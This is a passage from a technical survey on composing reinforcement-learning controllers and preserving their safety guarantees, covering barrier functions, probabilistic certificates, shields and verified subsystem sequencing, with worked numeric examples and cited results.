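| Right | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.242 |

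The last column gives the normalised geometric mean of the two policies. This policy is exactly optimal for the average of the two rewards. There are no later decisions, so averaging the soft Q-functions involves no approximation and divergence correction would change nothing.

The problem is in the objective. At a temperature of 1, with a reference policy that picks each action equally often, going straight in task 1 is worth 1.44 less than going left and 2.94 more than going right. In task 2, left and right are swapped. Averaged over the two tasks, going straight is therefore worth 0.75 more than going to either side.

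If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, a weaker bound still holds for averaged rewards. The optimal distribution over whole paths is then the normalised geometric mean of the components' path distributions, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$P^*(A) \le \frac{\sqrt{P_1(A)\,P_2(A)}}{O}, \qquad O = \sum_{\text{paths}}\sqrt{P_1(\text{path})\,P_2(\text{path})}.$$

In the example, the overlap $O$ is 0.369, and $0.19/0.369 = 0.515$, so the composite reaches the bound. If two controllers each enter a stairwell in 1 per cent of runs and their overlap is 0.05, the bound is 20 per cent.

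A designer can lower the risk by adding a collision penalty to both tasks. A penalty of 1.51 brings the composite's collision probability back to 0.19, but each component must then be much safer than the composite, with a collision probability of only 0.049. If either component never hits the pillar, the composite never does. With soft-maximum composition, by contrast, every component must avoid the pillar to ensure that the composite does.

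### Fixed shares can combine incompatible plans

Suppose a robot has to pass two obstacles in a row. One controller turns left both times and the other turns right both times. Both routes are safe, but changing sides between the obstacles is fatal.

If the robot picks a controller at each obstacle with equal probability, it changes sides between one obstacle and the next half the time. With five obstacles, it would survive only one run in 16. Uneven probabilities help, but even at 0.9 and 0.1, the robot fails in 18 per cent of runs with two obstacles.

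With state-dependent shares, the robot never fails. Suppose the passive dynamics turn left or right with equal probability, and each task accepts only its own route. At the start, each task has a desirability of one quarter, so the shares are equal. After a left turn, the desirability is one half for the left-hand task and zero for the right-hand one, so the left-hand controller has a share of 1. This works only if the state records which way the robot turned first.

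### Certificates that cover different regions

Many safety certificates for robots use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is non-negative exactly in the states that count as safe. The controller must choose commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary of the safe set, but it has to slow down on the way and may not cross. A safety filter enforces this by replacing each proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

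*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) gives a simple example of two such certificates that conflict. A point moves along a line at any speed between $-1$ and 1. One controller is certified to keep the point at $x \ge 0$, and another is certified to keep it at $x \le 1$. The first controller moves the point right from 0.5 at full speed for two units of time, so it reaches 2.5. This satisfies the first controller's guarantee, but the point has left the region that the second certificate covers.

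Ahmad and Leahy attribute such failures to the switch from one controller to the next. In this example, however, the point crosses $x = 1$ before any switch, because the active controller does not account for the other constraint.

Blending the two controllers' commands can fail too. At $x = 1$, the first controller may command a speed of 1 and the second a speed of 0. Their average, 0.5, moves the point out of the second region.

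Ahmad and Leahy prove that a sequence of controllers is safe if all of them enforce one shared barrier. For $k$ barriers $h_i$, they use

$$\tilde h(x) = -\varepsilon\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(-h_i(x)/\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log k.$$

The first term is the soft minimum that defines the final cost in Todorov's theorem. It means "either goal" there but "all constraints" here, because a high barrier value is good and the soft minimum is high only if every barrier value is high. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shared barrier keeps the point between about 0.035 and 0.965.

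The system must start where $\tilde h$ is non-negative, and $\tilde h$ must itself be a valid barrier function, meaning that in every state some available command satisfies its inequality. Limits on the robot's speed or force can leave some states with no such command, even if each $h_i$ is valid.

When the controllers share a barrier, the composition rule preserves safety, so the composite needs no separate check. But the controllers' original separate certificates are not enough, because every controller needs a filter for the joint constraint.

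The researchers ran 3,000 random simulations of a wheeled robot, with two to five barriers and two to six controllers in sequence:

- **One barrier per controller.** The estimated chance of failure per handoff rose from 54 per cent with two barriers to 90 per cent with five. With six controllers, fewer than 10 per cent of runs were safe.
- **All barriers as separate constraints.** The constraints sometimes conflicted, and only 58 per cent of runs were safe with five barriers and six controllers. When no command satisfied every constraint, the program applied the unfiltered command, so a more cautious fallback might have done better.
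- **One shared barrier.** All runs were safe. Every run started inside the shared safe set, as the theorem requires, but the researchers did not prove that a suitable command would always exist.

### When the stored values are only estimates

The correct shares depend on the desirability functions, which a robot often has to learn. For two equally weighted components, an error of $e$ in the difference between their costs-to-go multiplies the ratio of their shares by $\exp(e/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. If the true shares are equal, an error of 1 changes them to 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same error gives one component a share of 0.99995. Errors in soft Q-functions have the same effect on agents that choose actions.

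The safety bound still holds if an error is the same in every state, because the error only changes the fixed weight $w_k$, and the bound holds for all non-negative weights. But errors that vary from state to state can make the robot switch plans midway.

In the two-obstacle example, suppose the learned desirability of the right-hand task after a left turn is 0.05 instead of zero. The right-hand controller then has a share of $0.05/0.55$, so the robot changes sides in 9 per cent of the runs in which it has turned left. Such an error is likely because the composite needs the desirability in that state, but the right-hand controller never turns left, so its own runs provide no data there.

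A certificate for a neural network has a related limit. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) learn each policy together with a certificate, a function $V(x)$ that bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state. $V$ is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least some number $\ell > 1$ in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches its target, $V$ must fall on average at each step. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a $1/\ell$ chance of ever growing from 1 to $\ell$, so with $\ell = 20$ the system has at most a 5 per cent chance of entering an unsafe state.

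This condition averages over the next states that one particular policy produces. Retraining the network or blending it with another changes that average, so the old proof no longer applies.

An exception is when the same function $V$ satisfies the condition for two controllers. If the composite picks one of them at random at each step, the average of $V$ after the step is a weighted average of the two controllers' averages, which are both low enough. The certificate therefore covers every such mixture, even if the mixing weights are wrong. If the two controllers have different targets, it covers the run until the system reaches either target.

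The certificate does not cover averaged rewards, because the resulting policy is not a mixture of the original policies. In the pillar example, let $V$ be 1 at the start, 5 at the pillar and 0 on either side. After one step, the average of $V$ is 0.95 under each original policy and under every mixture of them, but 2.58 under the policy for averaged rewards. Averaging two controllers' commands can also invalidate the certificate, because the average of two safe forces may move the system to a state that neither force would.

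### Filtering the blended command

The 2021 design of Song and colleagues, from the previous section, filters the component commands, mixes them, and then filters the mixture. The filters use barrier functions to keep each drone in a team away from every obstacle.

In practice, safety depends on the second filter, the final check on the composite, though in theory this filter is unnecessary. The barrier inequality is linear in the command, so if all the component commands satisfy it in the drone's current state, any weighted average of them does too. But in the simulations, the composite controller did not respond to the drone's new states as feedback control would, so the component commands could have been computed for states the drone was no longer in.

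Each single-task test had ten runs. Without a filter, a lone drone did not reliably avoid the lowest obstacle, and in a team of three, one drone sometimes hit an obstacle. With the filter, all the drones kept the required distance.

Song and colleagues then composed controllers for targets at (35,28) and (35,14) to reach a new target at (35,21). A single drone and a team of five both avoided the obstacles but only came within a tolerance circle around the target. Uneven weights cannot explain the miss, because the two old targets were equally far from the new one. Song and colleagues describe the composite as inexact and fragile to noise, and they ran several simulations and chose the best actions from them.

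They also state that the filter keeps a drone safe with probability 1. Their condition does not guarantee this, because it limits only the average change in $h$. For example, if $h(x) = x$ and the system follows $dx = u\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega$, the command $u = -x$ satisfies the condition everywhere, but the noise is certain to push $x$ below zero eventually. The safety margin around each obstacle makes a collision less likely without ruling it out.

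### Shields that check every action

A shield restricts an agent to actions that a program has found to be safe. The check applies to any action the agent proposes, including actions from a blend of policies.

Computing a shield for a large environment can take too long, especially if the agent cannot observe its exact state, because the shield must then account for every state the agent might be in. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) therefore divide the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and compute a local shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it.

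The combined shield provably allows no action that leads to a forbidden state if the parts cover all states, each part includes the starting states that lie in it, and the model contains every transition that can really occur. The rule for combining the parts makes the shield correct, and the shield keeps the agent safe by checking each action.

The theorem does not guarantee that an allowed action always exists. Each local shield treats the first state outside its part as the end of the run, so it may let the agent enter a neighbouring part at a point where every action could lead to a forbidden state. The neighbour's shield would then allow no action.

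In one maze with 257 states, computing the shield in parts took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for a single shield. In a maze with 401 states, the parts took 1,605 seconds, while the single shield was still unfinished after 100,000. The table shows the average results for agents that learned with and without shields.

| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs after learning |
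|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Shield built from parts | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) allows a small amount of risk. Its agent has a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy solely for staying safe. Before each action, a shield computes the probability of an eventual safety violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the step's risk budget $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

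The safety rule can depend on the agent's history, like the earlier rule against visiting both a contaminated room and a clean one. A finite state machine tracks this history, as in *Skill Machines*.

By the main theorem, the agent violates the rule with probability at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below $\epsilon$ and the step budgets sum to at most $\epsilon$. This bound holds for any task policy, so it would apply to a composite controller with faulty shares or a dangerous objective.

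However, the two risks can add up. Let $\epsilon$ be 5 per cent, with a budget of 0.05 per cent for the first step and 4.95 per cent for the second. Suppose the agent must first cross a bridge that fails 4.9 per cent of the time under any policy. It may then take an optional action with another 4.9 per cent risk, which is within the second budget. The total risk is 9.6 per cent. The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets, which can approach $2\epsilon$.

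The shield also needs accurate probabilities. If the agent learns them from experience, the number of times it must try every action in every state is of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which a dangerous action shows its effect, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates are wrong, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.01$, 100 states and 4 actions, this is about a billion tries per state and action, leaving constant factors aside.

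The method did much better in practice than this figure suggests. In tests on small environments, it reached its safety target in almost every case, including when it had to learn the probabilities. With known probabilities, it achieved higher returns than an earlier shield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two. In one of them, its measured safety was 95.1 per cent against a target of 96 per cent, a shortfall about as large as the reported uncertainty.

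### Verified subsystems in sequence

The remaining designs avoid blending by running one subsystem at a time. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) give each subsystem a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, the subsystem must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least $p_c$. One subsystem can follow another only if its entry states include all of the other's exit states.

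A small high-level model represents each subsystem as a single move that succeeds with probability $p_c$ and otherwise ends in failure. A planner uses this model to choose the sequence of subsystems. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) states that, for any such plan, the real system completes its task at least as often as the model predicts if each $p_c$ is a true lower bound on that subsystem's probability of success.

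Here the composition rule makes the whole safe if each part meets its bound. The rule avoids the earlier problem of certificates that hold only on average over starting states, because $p_c$ must hold from every entry state.

Neary and colleagues test the design in a labyrinth where touching lava ends the run in failure. The system must reach its goal with probability at least 0.95. If the route passes through three rooms, a success rate of 0.98 in each is not enough, because $0.98^3$ is about 0.941. Each subsystem needs a success rate of about 0.983 for three rooms, or about 0.995 for ten.

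The program calculates these targets from the overall requirement. If a subsystem cannot meet its target within its training budget, the program updates the model and may choose a route that avoids that room. It does not train subsystems that the route does not use.

The success rates are estimated from sample runs, so the overall guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates. To support a success rate of 0.983 with 95 per cent confidence, a subsystem would have to succeed in about 175 consecutive runs. Those runs would also have to cover its worst entry state.

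Žikelić and colleagues rely on proofs instead of samples. They divide a task into a graph of stages, each of which must reach one region while avoiding another, and learn a policy with its own certificate $V$ for each stage. Multiplying the stages' guaranteed success probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of completing the whole route, so safety again comes from the composition rule. The method requires a model of the system and its random disturbances. They tested it in a simulated nine-room environment.

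Long routes need strong certificates, because five stages that each have a guaranteed 95 per cent chance of success give a guarantee of only 77 per cent for the whole route. Žikelić and colleagues therefore also prove a tighter bound on the success probability that each certificate implies.
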